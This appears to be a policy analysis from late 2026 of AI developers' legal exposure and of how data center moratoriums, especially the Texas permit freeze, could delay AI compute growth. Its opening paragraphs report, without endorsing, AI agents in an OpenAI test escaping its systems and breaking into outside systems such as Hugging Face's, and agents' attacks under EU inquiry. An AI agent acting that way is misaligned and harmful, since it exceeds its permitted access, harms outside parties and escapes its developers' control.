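California's legal grounds don't depend on a sale. A business can engage in an unfair practice while developing a product, and a factory can be a nuisance before it ships anything. The agents also left OpenAI's systems and entered other people's, so the company can hardly call the episode purely internal. Under AB 316, it can't use the agents' autonomy as a defense.

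Someone harmed by a test could also sue for negligence by showing that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this foreseeably caused the harm. But California courts often refuse to award negligence damages for financial losses when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. Hugging Face's bill for investigating the attack might be such a loss. Federal computer-crime law lets hacking victims sue in some cases, but it requires intentional access, and no OpenAI employee appears to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

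Ordinary law probably can apply to a test that escapes and damages something outside, but it is much harder to apply to one that stays contained, however dangerous the model, because no outsider has been harmed yet. The AI Act's exclusion for research creates a similar problem in Europe. Bot Mutiny cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' attacks, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

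Public nuisance cases can also take many years. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000. A judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion in 2014, an appeals court narrowed the order, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. A preliminary injunction can come within weeks or months, but only if a judge thinks the state will probably win. OpenAI would point to the changes it has already made.

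Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models, a far broader request than Bonta's (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs include Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the consumer group Public Citizen. Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance, and they ask the court to treat the pursuit of superintelligence as an unlawful practice in itself.

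An order against all five companies would delay frontier development, but it is the least likely outcome of any of these suits. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. These groups argue that they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case about a medical association. Even if that argument succeeds, they must persuade one trial judge to halt an industry over harms that mostly haven't happened, while Congress is considering its own rules.

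### Would ruinous damages make developers slow down?

Some legal scholars think that large enough damages could slow developers down. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, made the best-known case for this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He points out that no court could make a company pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, because the company would be bankrupt and the courts might no longer function. A developer that considers only the damages it could pay will therefore take too much risk.

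Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases where a similar failure did limited harm. To use invented numbers, suppose each new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $100 million per model. If one model in ten causes a smaller accident of the same kind, courts would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each accident to make developers bear the full expected cost of the disaster. Weil also argues that courts should treat some AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable for harm caused by the activity, even if there were no product or sale.

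This would affect training and internal testing in a way that ordinary product liability doesn't, and the Hugging Face break-in is close to the kind of warning accident Weil had in mind. But current law limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the victim's actual losses would be constitutional. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, the $1 billion in the example would be 200 times its losses. Legislators could try to avoid this limit with a fine or a tax based on risk, but that would be catastrophic-risk regulation rather than a by-product of ordinary injury law.

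The damages must also be large enough to justify the cost of avoiding them. Anthropic took in about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that testing a model for another month would cost it a tenth of that, or $390 million, because some customers would choose a rival. If the company faced a $1.5 billion judgment, the extra month would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of losing by at least 26 percentage points. If the judgment would take all of the $131 billion the company had on hand, a reduction of 0.3 points would be enough. Damages large enough to threaten the company could therefore justify a lot of caution, as long as its managers believed that a court would award them and that more testing would help.

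Insurance also affects this calculation. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, the lead plaintiff among the nonprofits, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Some insurers have sought to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, less than 1% of what it spent that year. A company without cover has to pay damages from its own funds, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. But it has no insurer requiring it to run tests, and once the likely damages exceed everything it owns, larger damages give it no further reason to be careful.

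The kind of caution developers chose would matter just as much. If they are liable only for released products, they can test for longer before release, which need not delay the next model. If they are liable for what models do during development, they have a reason to run fewer risky experiments or to pause until their test environments are secure. They also have a reason to record less about what goes wrong, since their incident reports may become evidence against them.

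Weil's mechanism would slow the frontier only if courts imposed very large damages for accidents during development, on all the leading companies, and soon enough to affect the next model. So far the damages are small or undisclosed, and almost all the suits over injuries to users concern released chatbots. California's suit could change the law on accidents during development, but the penalties it seeks are modest unless a judge counts a very large number of violations. An injunction is more likely than those penalties to delay OpenAI.

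## Do limits on data center sites and power reduce the computing being built?

Most injury lawsuits concern models that developers have already trained. Limits on data centers apply earlier, because a county that refuses a building permit or a state that refuses a grid connection can keep chips from running at a site.

By October 2026, American towns and counties had adopted more than 300 moratoriums on data centers, and three states had frozen some approvals. These measures have delayed only a small part of what the industry is building. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, but much less of the 2028 capacity is. A year-long permit freeze in Texas could set the world's AI compute back by up to about eight weeks.

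### The approvals a data center needs

Whoever builds a data center needs approval from several public bodies and a utility. The builder is usually a cloud company or a property firm rather than the AI developer that will train models there.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What the builder can't do without it | A pause in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning | City or county | Build on the land | Santa Fe County, New Mexico, for 18 months from June 30 |
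| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Draw power from the grid | Texas, from August 3 |
| Air permit | State environmental agency | Install gas turbines or large backup generators | Texas, from September 21, and Oregon, from October 9 |
| Stormwater or discharge permit | State environmental agency | Clear the land, or release waste water | The same two states, on the same dates |

A moratorium usually stops only one or two of the approvals a data center needs, and builders need them at different times. They normally get zoning approval first. They need the stormwater permit before clearing the site and the air permit before installing generators, but they may not need final permission to draw power until the building is nearly finished. A pause on zoning therefore doesn't affect a project that was zoned last year. A freeze on air permits can still stop that project, while leaving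 a neighboring one without turbines unaffected.

The federal government has little say in data center siting, zoning and permits, which are overwhelmingly state and local matters according to the Congressional Research Service, as cited in *Resolved*, a guide for student debaters.

### How much the local bans have delayed

The most detailed evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 sites. In September 2026, the firm's analysts reviewed the projects in places with local restrictions and found roughly 20 GW of planned capacity, of which they estimated that only 1.5 GW faced delay (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

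The firm repeated the analysis in October. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, all in three projects, was likely to be late. The delayed share had risen from about 8% to 11%, but the delayed capacity was still small compared with the 38 GW that the firm expected to open in 2027. The October figure leaves out the Texas permit freeze, which was in force at the time and covered far more capacity than any local ban.

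Most local bans cover the wrong place, permit or months to stop a data center from being built. Many local governments pass them before anyone has proposed a data center. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes a six-month moratorium in Harpersville, Alabama, which had received no proposal, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where no specific project was planned. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centers for a year after Google proposed a $2 billion one across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, where Superior's council has no authority.

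When a ban does cover a real project, the builder often already has a permit. American law generally lets builders finish what they have lawfully begun, even if the council later changes the rules. Other projects aren't ready to apply. Barkin and colleagues found that most of the capacity in restricted areas either had this legal protection or would not need the affected approval until after the ban expired.

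An audit of known projects omits those that nobody proposed because of a ban. Independence County, for example, might have attracted a data center in 2029 but now probably won't. As more counties ban data centers, builders will have fewer sites and may have to pay more for them. The audits are good evidence about the next year or two but much weaker evidence about 2030.

### Why another count is so much larger

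Figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, seem to contradict all this. The group's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Fortune (2026) reported that this matched the scale of opposition in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gave a lower count for the second quarter, 45 projects worth $68 billion. But those 45 were more than half of the new projects the group tracked that quarter, according to 金融界's *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report.

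Data Center Watch counts projects disrupted by any local opposition, while the SemiAnalysis audits cover only places with a moratorium. If residents persuade a council to reject a single rezoning request, only Data Center Watch would count that project. Its total also combines projects that opponents stopped for good with those they delayed, so it doesn't show how much time developers lost.

Dollars are also hard to convert into computing capacity. If the announced prices cover only the building and power equipment, at $10 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion comes to 13 GW. If they also include chips, at perhaps $50 billion per gigawatt in all, it comes to less than 3 GW.

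The biggest disagreement is about which projects would have been built. Builders often announce or apply for more sites than they intend to use, and a town that blocks a plan with no financing, tenant or power supply does not reduce the computing being built. SemiAnalysis argued in June that most local opposition was aimed at such projects, according to 虎嗅网's *美国数据中心建设放缓恐慌被指误判* (2026), a Chinese summary of its article. Builders in Texas had asked the main grid operator for more than 410 GW of connections, and SemiAnalysis expected about 311 GW of that never to be built.

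Both organizations have a commercial interest in what they report. SemiAnalysis sells its model to large cloud companies, chip vendors and investors, many of whom have money in the construction boom, and its analysts openly scorn people who doubt that the boom will continue. But it also has an incentive to be accurate, because customers would have reason to leave if its forecasts kept failing. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, sells reports on political risk, which are worth more to buyers when the risk looks serious.

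The SemiAnalysis figures are more useful for judging the pace of AI because they are in gigawatts and include dates. However, the project-level data is behind a paywall, so outsiders largely have to take the figures on trust. Data Center Watch is better for tracking how fast opposition is growing. It counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later.

### State moratoriums and the November votes

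A state can stop far more construction than a county can, and its environmental agency controls permits that even a half-finished project may still need. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York issued the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that cloud companies and AI developers use. Oregon had already frozen data centers on state land, and on October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027.

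Maine's legislature came close to a statewide ban in the spring, before New York acted. The ban would have been politically significant but would have had almost no effect on compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that it would have affected less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity, which is under 0.01% of what the firm expects American builders to add in 2028.

Voters have been even more hostile to data centers than legislators have. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, favored restrictions or went against development (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Because these measures were local, most of the reasons that local bans miss large projects also apply to them.

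The elections for governor may matter more. Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues studied 13 states with large additions planned for 2028, ten of which were electing a governor. Of the 20 major-party nominees, nine wanted to pause new construction and 11 wanted to attach conditions to it, with the two parties about evenly split. If every state with a nominee who favored a pause had elected one, those states would have contained about 30 GW of capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive nominee had won in every state, the states with governors who favored a pause would have contained 5.7 GW. Texas elected a governor who had promised a moratorium, and Georgia elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had campaigned for a statewide pause.

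Conditions are much easier for builders to deal with than a pause. A builder can pay for a grid upgrade, redesign the cooling system or negotiate with the neighbors, and then carry on. Barkin and colleagues expected several of the most common demands to become normal practice anyway, and Amazon and Google had already begun to give up the nondisclosure agreements that many communities resent. During a pause, a builder that still needs a permit can't get one by spending money or negotiating, and has to wait until the state starts issuing them again.

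The federal moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would restrict construction the most. It covers new sites and expansions of existing ones, so builders couldn't avoid it by adding buildings to a campus they already own. It would also override the mix of local rules that lets most projects through.

### The Texas freeze

The restriction that came closest to affecting the national total was in Texas. In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed a law that gave large data centers a 20-year sales tax exemption, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, when he was running for re-election and rural communities were complaining about the strain on power and water, he had begun calling for an end to the tax break.

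On August 3, Texas Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves most of the state. New large data centers could not get approval to connect during the audit. The audit covered tax breaks, power and water use, and effects on neighbors. Weber (2026) reported in *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* that ERCOT was also checking whether projects were ready to build. Three days after the order, analysts at BloombergNEF, an energy research group, estimated that the pause put 20% of the US data center pipeline at risk of delay, according to Walton (2026) in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*.

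At that point a builder with its own gas turbines could still go ahead without the grid. On September 21 Abbott blocked that too, by ordering the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues the state's air and stormwater permits, to grant none to data centers until the projects had completed ERCOT's audit and a separate water audit. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, called the order the latest in a series of escalating moves before the election.

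For about a month, the strictest freeze in the country was only partly enforced, because TCEQ kept issuing permits. FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, two advocacy groups, identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. Some builders had got construction permits through an automated filing system that was still running. TCEQ then suspended 17 of the approvals, shut the system down and told builders to apply on paper.

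Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the permit freeze as soon as voting ended. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering its information. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16, after an eight-week freeze. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported the change on November 17.

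SpaceX, a frontier developer, received one of the first approvals, an air permit for a gas-fired power plant at Starbase, in the far south of the state. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 megawatts and would serve a proposed $24 billion data center. If SpaceX was otherwise ready to build, the freeze delayed the project by at most eight weeks.

KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 large electricity users by November 5 but had not published its findings by early December. At that point it was asking data center companies for permission to make their answers public. It aimed to release the full report on December 10, and state regulators planned to discuss it a week later.

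### What the next governor could do

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. During the campaign she promised an immediate moratorium on new permits until the legislature passed "real protections". *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists some of what she wants, including skilled union labor, a ban on nondisclosure agreements and proof that households won't pay more. She has also called for ending the subsidies and giving communities a say in where data centers go.

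She could replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs TCEQ and the utility commission. New laws will take longer, because the regular session runs from January 12 to May 31 and bills that pass in the spring generally take effect on September 1. A moratorium could last a little over four months if it ended when the new laws passed, and would last more than seven if it ended when they took effect.

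She may settle for less than a moratorium. Since winning, she has told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas", and has said she looks forward to working with Elon Musk if Texans benefit. But analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought Abbott's rush to issue permits would make Democrats press her to take a firm stand. The rush also gives builders about nine weeks to collect permits before she can stop them, so the projects furthest along may never be subject to her moratorium.

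### Why 2027 is mostly settled and 2028 is not

Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Most data centers opening in 2027 therefore had to break ground before the state freezes began. Barkin and colleagues counted 33.8 GW due to open that year in the 20 leading states, with about three-quarters of it already under construction.

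The pattern is similar worldwide. *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that builders will add more than 50 GW of data center capacity in 2027, roughly as much as existed worldwide at the end of 2024. It identifies 40 campuses, totaling more than 24 GW, where construction was well advanced. Most were over half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place.

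Some investors doubt that so much will open on time. Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter had a hunch that builders would manage only about 25 GW in 2027, though the campuses in that one group of 40 would nearly supply that much. Still, late equipment and worker shortages could leave the total well below a forecast of 50 GW. Moratoriums would explain little of any shortfall in 2027, since a project that has its permits and half its buildings needs few further approvals.

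The SemiAnalysis model projects 62.2 GW of net additions in the United States in 2028, and builders haven't started on most of it. A campus that takes 12 to 18 months to build has to break ground between the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027 to open in the middle of 2028. Oregon's freeze will be in force during those months, and Hinojosa may impose a new one. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the 2028 total, and Barkin and colleagues considered a long TCEQ freeze the biggest single risk to their forecast.

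### What a long Texas freeze would cost

Before the election, Barkin and colleagues considered what would happen if the September freeze continued. It would have lasted about eight months if Texas had reopened permits at the end of the legislative session, and nearly a year if the state had waited for new laws to take effect. A rough calculation converts those periods into lost time for AI.

Thirty percent of 62.2 GW is 18.7 GW. Suppose that builders had planned to open this capacity evenly over 2028, and that the freeze delays every project by as long as the freeze lasts. An eight-month freeze would then push two-thirds of it, or 12.4 GW, into 2029, and a twelve-month freeze would push back all of it.

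The rest of the world would keep building. The United States accounts for about three-quarters of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 (38 of 50 GW). If that share holds in 2028, the world will add about 82 GW that year, and the missing Texas capacity would be 15% of that total after an eight-month freeze and 23% after a twelve-month freeze.

The loss is smaller as a share of all AI compute, because the chips already running are unaffected. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has since 2022, 70% of the stock at the end of 2028 will have been added that year. An eight-month freeze would reduce the year-end stock by about 11%, and a twelve-month freeze by about 16%. Under the delay formula given earlier, these reductions correspond to delays of 34 and 53 days.

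| Length of Texas freeze | Capacity missing at the end of 2028 | Delay if every project slips | Delay if half the capacity slips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 19 to May 31, 2027 | 6.7 GW | 18 days | 9 days |
| January 19 to September 1, 2027 | 11.5 GW | 32 days | 15 days |
| 8 months | 12.4 GW | 34 days | 17 days |
| 12 months | 18.7 GW | 53 days | 25 days |

Only the top two rows are relevant now that Abbott has lifted the freeze. If Hinojosa imposed a moratorium on her first day and kept it until the new laws took effect, the delay would be about a month at most. It would probably be shorter, because some projects already have permits, some won't need them until the autumn, and others have enough slack in their schedules to absorb a few months.

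The length of the delay barely depends on how fast compute is growing. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, less of the stock would be new, so the freeze would remove a smaller share of it, but the industry would also take longer to replace what it lost. These two effects nearly cancel out, so the twelve-month freeze would delay the industry by 59 days instead of 53.

The delay would also be temporary, unless builders canceled projects or had too few workers to catch up once Texas resumed issuing permits.

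A freeze could delay an individual developer much more than the world average. Suppose a company that quadruples its compute every year planned to put half of its 2028 additions in Texas. On the same assumptions, an eight-month freeze would put it two and a half months behind, and a twelve-month freeze would put it four months behind. OpenAI has an obvious stake in Texas because Oracle runs a very large campus for it in Abilene. But Anthropic or Google could still reach the next level of capability on time if it had built elsewhere.

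If the 2.3 GW of local delays in the October audit all slipped from 2027 into 2028, the same method gives an overall delay of about ten days. A national moratorium that stopped every American addition in 2028 would cause a delay of between seven and eight months by the end of that year, and more for every year it remained in force. Of all the proposed limits on data centers, only a national moratorium would cause a long delay by this method, and it is the least likely to pass.

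### Telling a ban from a shortage

Data centers open late for many reasons unrelated to the law. In the spring of 2026, a claim spread that half of the American capacity due that year would be late or canceled. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim to an April 1 Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts, such as transformers and switches. The claim therefore doesn't show that local opposition works, though some people cite it as proof.

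The claim was also probably wrong. It rested on figures from Sightline Climate, a research firm that found only 5 GW under construction out of 12 GW planned for 2026. SemiAnalysis checked satellite images and found that the two largest cloud companies were building more than 5 GW by themselves. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast for the big cloud companies' own North American data centers at the end of 2026 by only 1%, and its forecast for leased ones by less than 5%. If bans had removed much capacity in 2026, those forecasts would have changed more.

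Ordinary construction problems can delay a data center as long as a permit freeze can. Nebius, a cloud company, planned to finish a campus in New Jersey in four months and took ten. If the state had refused to approve the backup generators for the first five of those ten months, the campus might still have opened on the same day. A freeze delays a project only when the project could otherwise have gone ahead, so adding the length of a freeze to the length of an equipment delay can overstate the total delay.

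The grid is a harder case because the power shortage and the legal limits affect each other. SemiAnalysis expects annual data center additions in the United States to rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW by 2030, and grid capacity isn't growing fast enough to supply them. It therefore expects well over half of new American data centers to generate their own power from 2028. Most on-site gas plants need an air permit, which gives state environmental agencies more control over the industry than they had when nearly all data centers relied on the grid. A freeze on air permits in 2028 could stop many more projects than it would have in 2024.

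An audit can speed up construction. If ERCOT removes speculative projects from its queue, serious ones may get connected sooner. Abbott's August order could therefore delay some builders by a few months but save others more time than that.

Oracle's Project Jupiter, in southern New Mexico, is the clearest case of approvals holding up a site intended for a frontier developer. OpenAI and Oracle announced it in 2025 as part of Stargate, their joint program of very large data centers. By June 2026, SemiAnalysis had moved its forecast for the opening from 2026 to 2029 and listed the project among those held up by approvals and compliance. Ontiveros and colleagues also mention a delay at the site in April attributed to "force majeure", a contract term for events outside a company's control that can excuse late delivery. Permit problems would fit that term, but other problems could too.

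A three-year delay is far longer than any delay in the Texas table. But Project Jupiter is one of several campuses in the program, and there is no public sign that OpenAI postponed a model because of the delay. The power capacity of the company's data centers roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. The delay will matter more if OpenAI was counting on New Mexico for its growth in 2027 and 2028 and can't find the same capacity elsewhere.

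Whether lost sites matter in 2028 depends partly on the supply of chips. Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors may become scarcer than buildings and power in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, there will be more finished data centers than chips to fill them, so a freeze in Texas would mostly change where the chips run, and the delays in the table would shrink toward zero. If buildings and power are still the scarcest inputs, every gigawatt that Texas holds back will leave chips unused.

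## Can developers get around the limits by moving, substituting or changing the law?

If Texas refuses to connect a data center to the grid, the chips meant for it stay idle only until someone finds another place to run them. For most local limits, finding another site takes up to two years and costs little compared with the chips. A nationwide limit on construction or a court order against the developer itself would be much harder to avoid.

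### Building somewhere else

In 2019 Singapore's agencies stopped approving data centers anywhere in the country. They did this without a law or an announcement, according to a feature on the business site BeBeez. Builders worked it out when nobody could get a permit, and the government acknowledged the pause only in late 2020. It ended in July 2022 with a pilot scheme for selected companies, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Singapore announces data center capacity allocation call* (2026).

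Singapore had been adding roughly 150 megawatts (MW) of data center capacity a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. At that rate, three years without building would have left it about 450 MW short, which is nearly half of the roughly 1,000 MW that Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) says it had in 2021. The loss was also delayed, since Google and other cloud companies were still finishing data centers in 2022, three years after approvals stopped, according to the property firm JLL.

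Builders quickly planned data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, but took years longer to get them running. The market research firm DC Byte (2024) counted more than 1,500 MW of capacity there by February 2024, most of it added in the previous three years. That is over three times the capacity Singapore probably lost to the pause, but it includes projects at the earliest stage of planning. When Johor's first large facilities were opening, The Edge Singapore reported only about 200 MW in operation, most of it built for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and the internet company Sea.

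Johor could replace Singapore because Singapore's needs were small. If Texas stopped building in 2028, other states would have to build 43% more than SemiAnalysis expects to make up the difference. If the whole United States stopped, the rest of the world would have to build about four times as much as planned. Transformers, turbines and electricians are already scarce, so no group of countries could do that within a year or two.

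Money is a smaller obstacle. Singapore was the second most expensive place in the world to build a data center in 2025, at $14.53 per watt, according to Morgan Lewis. Paying that much instead of the $10 per watt assumed earlier would add $4.5 billion to the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, or 9% of the $50 billion it would otherwise cost with chips.

Moving within the United States is easier, but the choice of places is shrinking. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). A CBS exit poll in November found that substantial majorities in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their community (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). A builder that already holds permits for a second site may lose no time by switching to it, but one that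 has to start again needs 12 to 18 months for construction, plus the time it takes to get land, permits and power.

### The Gulf and the export license

American developers were planning data centers in the Gulf before the local bans spread. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project in Abu Dhabi whose first 200 MW were due in 2026. That November, xAI agreed to use a planned 500 MW data center in Saudi Arabia. Gulf governments can offer land, gas and capital, and local councils can't delay projects those governments want.

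But the US government decides whether the chips can be exported there. The Commerce Department didn't approve shipments to the Emirati and Saudi companies behind these projects until November 2025. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, enough to fill roughly 0.1 GW of data center capacity. War is also a risk, as Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar a month after OpenAI's announcement.

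*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to tighten export rules in the year-end defense bill. The push followed reports that US officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The main target is China, but tighter checks could also slow legitimate projects in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. If Congress ever halted data center construction at home, it could use export controls to stop developers from moving the chips abroad.

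### Moving the training but not the customers

Moving is less useful against rules that protect users or authors. The GDPR applies to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever its chips are, and an American can sue over a chatbot's advice regardless of where the model ran.

Copyright is a partial exception, because the law that applies is usually that of the country where the copying happens. Getty had to drop its training claim in London for that reason. Japan and Singapore both let companies copy works for data analysis under certain conditions, so a developer that lost in the American courts could try training there. But it would still want to sell the model to Americans, and copyright owners would argue that the model itself is an infringing copy. The Munich court accepted a version of that argument, while the London court rejected it. A developer that relied on the London ruling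 to move a multibillion-dollar training run would be taking a large risk.

### Generating power, giving it up or paying for it

A developer that can't get enough power from the grid can generate its own. xAI opened its Memphis data center in 2024 after 122 days of work, partly because it ran gas turbines on trailers while it waited for a larger grid connection. The county did not issue a permit for 15 of the turbines until July 2025, after months of objections from residents and environmental groups.

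Permanent plants take longer. In 2025 manufacturers of the largest turbines quoted waits of several years, though smaller turbines and engines were available sooner. The head of NextEra, a large American power company, put the cost of a new gas plant that year at about $2,400 per kilowatt. At that price, a gigawatt of generation adds about 5% to the combined cost of a data center and its chips. On-site power lets a builder avoid waiting for a slow utility, but it requires an air permit, which the state can refuse, as Texas and Oregon did this fall.

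Developers can also accept a power supply that the grid operator can interrupt. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to reform how they connect large customers. The operators must accommodate customers that bring their own generation or cut their use at peak times, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators connect large loads to transmission faster*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had proposed studying these customers' connection requests in as little as 60 days.

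Power interruptions need not delay a developer much. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new customers cut their annual power use by 0.25%, with the cuts made when demand is highest. Under the delay formula, losing 0.25% of compute delays a developer by less than a day.

The reforms will arrive unevenly. Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) explains that the orders set no single national tariff, so each operator has to work out its own terms. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* reports that the operators had to respond by August 17 and that the orders cover only their six regions. Those regions don't include Texas's main grid.

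Companies can also try to use money to reduce opposition. In 2026 several of the largest, including Microsoft and Anthropic, promised to cover the grid upgrades their data centers require. They could also credit household bills. A credit of $20 a month for each of 100,000 households near a 1 GW site would cost $24 million a year, about 0.05% of what the site and its chips cost to build. This might win over a county where people mainly resent their electricity bills. It would help less where they object to the noise, the water use or AI itself, and satisfying one county wouldn't end a statewide freeze.

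### Taking chips from customers

A developer that can't get more chips can reassign the ones it has. Most of the chips used to answer customers' requests can also run experiments or train models, and a company could switch many of them over within days or weeks.

A developer that protects its research by taking compute from inference loses revenue. Suppose Anthropic lost 10% of its compute and took the whole loss from inference. If customers' requests used 40% of its compute, as its 2025 spending suggests, it would have to cut that use by 25%. If revenue fell in proportion, it would lose $2.9 billion per quarter at its rate in the second quarter of 2026. It could probably lose less by limiting its least profitable users first or raising prices. With $131 billion on hand, it could afford this for a year or more.

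But a developer can move all its inference chips to research only once. If Anthropic had done so in 2025, its research compute would have risen by two-thirds, which is a little over four months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. It would then have had no more inference chips to move and no revenue from the customers they had served.

### Better software on the same chips

Some supporters of data center moratoriums worry that a halt would miss much of what makes AI more capable. A construction halt limits the chips available for training new models and running them at length. It does little to stop people from improving the tools around a finished model, such as the program that lets it edit files and run code, the instructions it receives for a task, or the tests that check its work. Because most of these tools are text files and ordinary software, inspectors couldn't count improvements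 to them the way they could count data centers from satellite photographs.

In SkillsBench, a 2026 test of AI agents, guides written by people raised the agents' success rate by about 16 percentage points on average. Guides that the models wrote for themselves didn't help, so at least in that test the gains still depended on human work.

Automatic checking can add more. If an agent solves half of its tasks and a reliable test catches every failure, a second attempt raises its success rate to 75% and a third to 87.5%, as long as the attempts are independent. The gain is smaller in practice because an agent often fails twice for the same reason. Extra attempts also use chips, so a halt would limit this method more than it would limit better instructions.

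Better training methods depend even more on compute. A company can test a new set of instructions on a few hundred tasks for perhaps a few thousand dollars. But it may need a series of increasingly large training runs to find out whether a new training method works at the frontier. The leading developers already devote most of their compute spending to experiments.

Economists don't agree on how badly a shortage of chips would slow this research. In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two reasonable models. Researchers could easily make up for scarce compute in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier AI models.

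Developers would improve their methods and tools with or without a halt. Better software therefore makes up for lost chips only if the halt pushes developers to find more improvements than they would have found anyway.

In the earlier example, a developer's effective compute grows eightfold a year because its compute grows fourfold and its methods become twice as good. If a complete halt prevented any new data center from opening, owners could still replace old chips with newer ones that do more work per watt. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so replacement might increase compute roughly 1.4-fold a year, rather than fourfold, if owners could afford it and the old buildings could cool the new chips.

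| During a complete halt | Methods still improve twofold a year | Methods improve only 1.4-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners keep the same chips | 3 years | About 6 years |
| Owners replace old chips (1.4-fold growth) | 2 years | About 3 years |

The table shows how long it would take to make what is normally one year's progress. Even in the most favorable case it would take twice as long, so software would only partly offset a complete halt, and progress would continue more slowly. The calculation leaves out tools built around models, which could shorten all four times, and it covers only the period after the data centers already under construction have opened.

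### Overriding state AI laws

Developers and their trade groups have spent much of the past two years asking Washington to replace state AI laws with a single, lighter federal standard, which is known as preemption. As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't passed such a standard.

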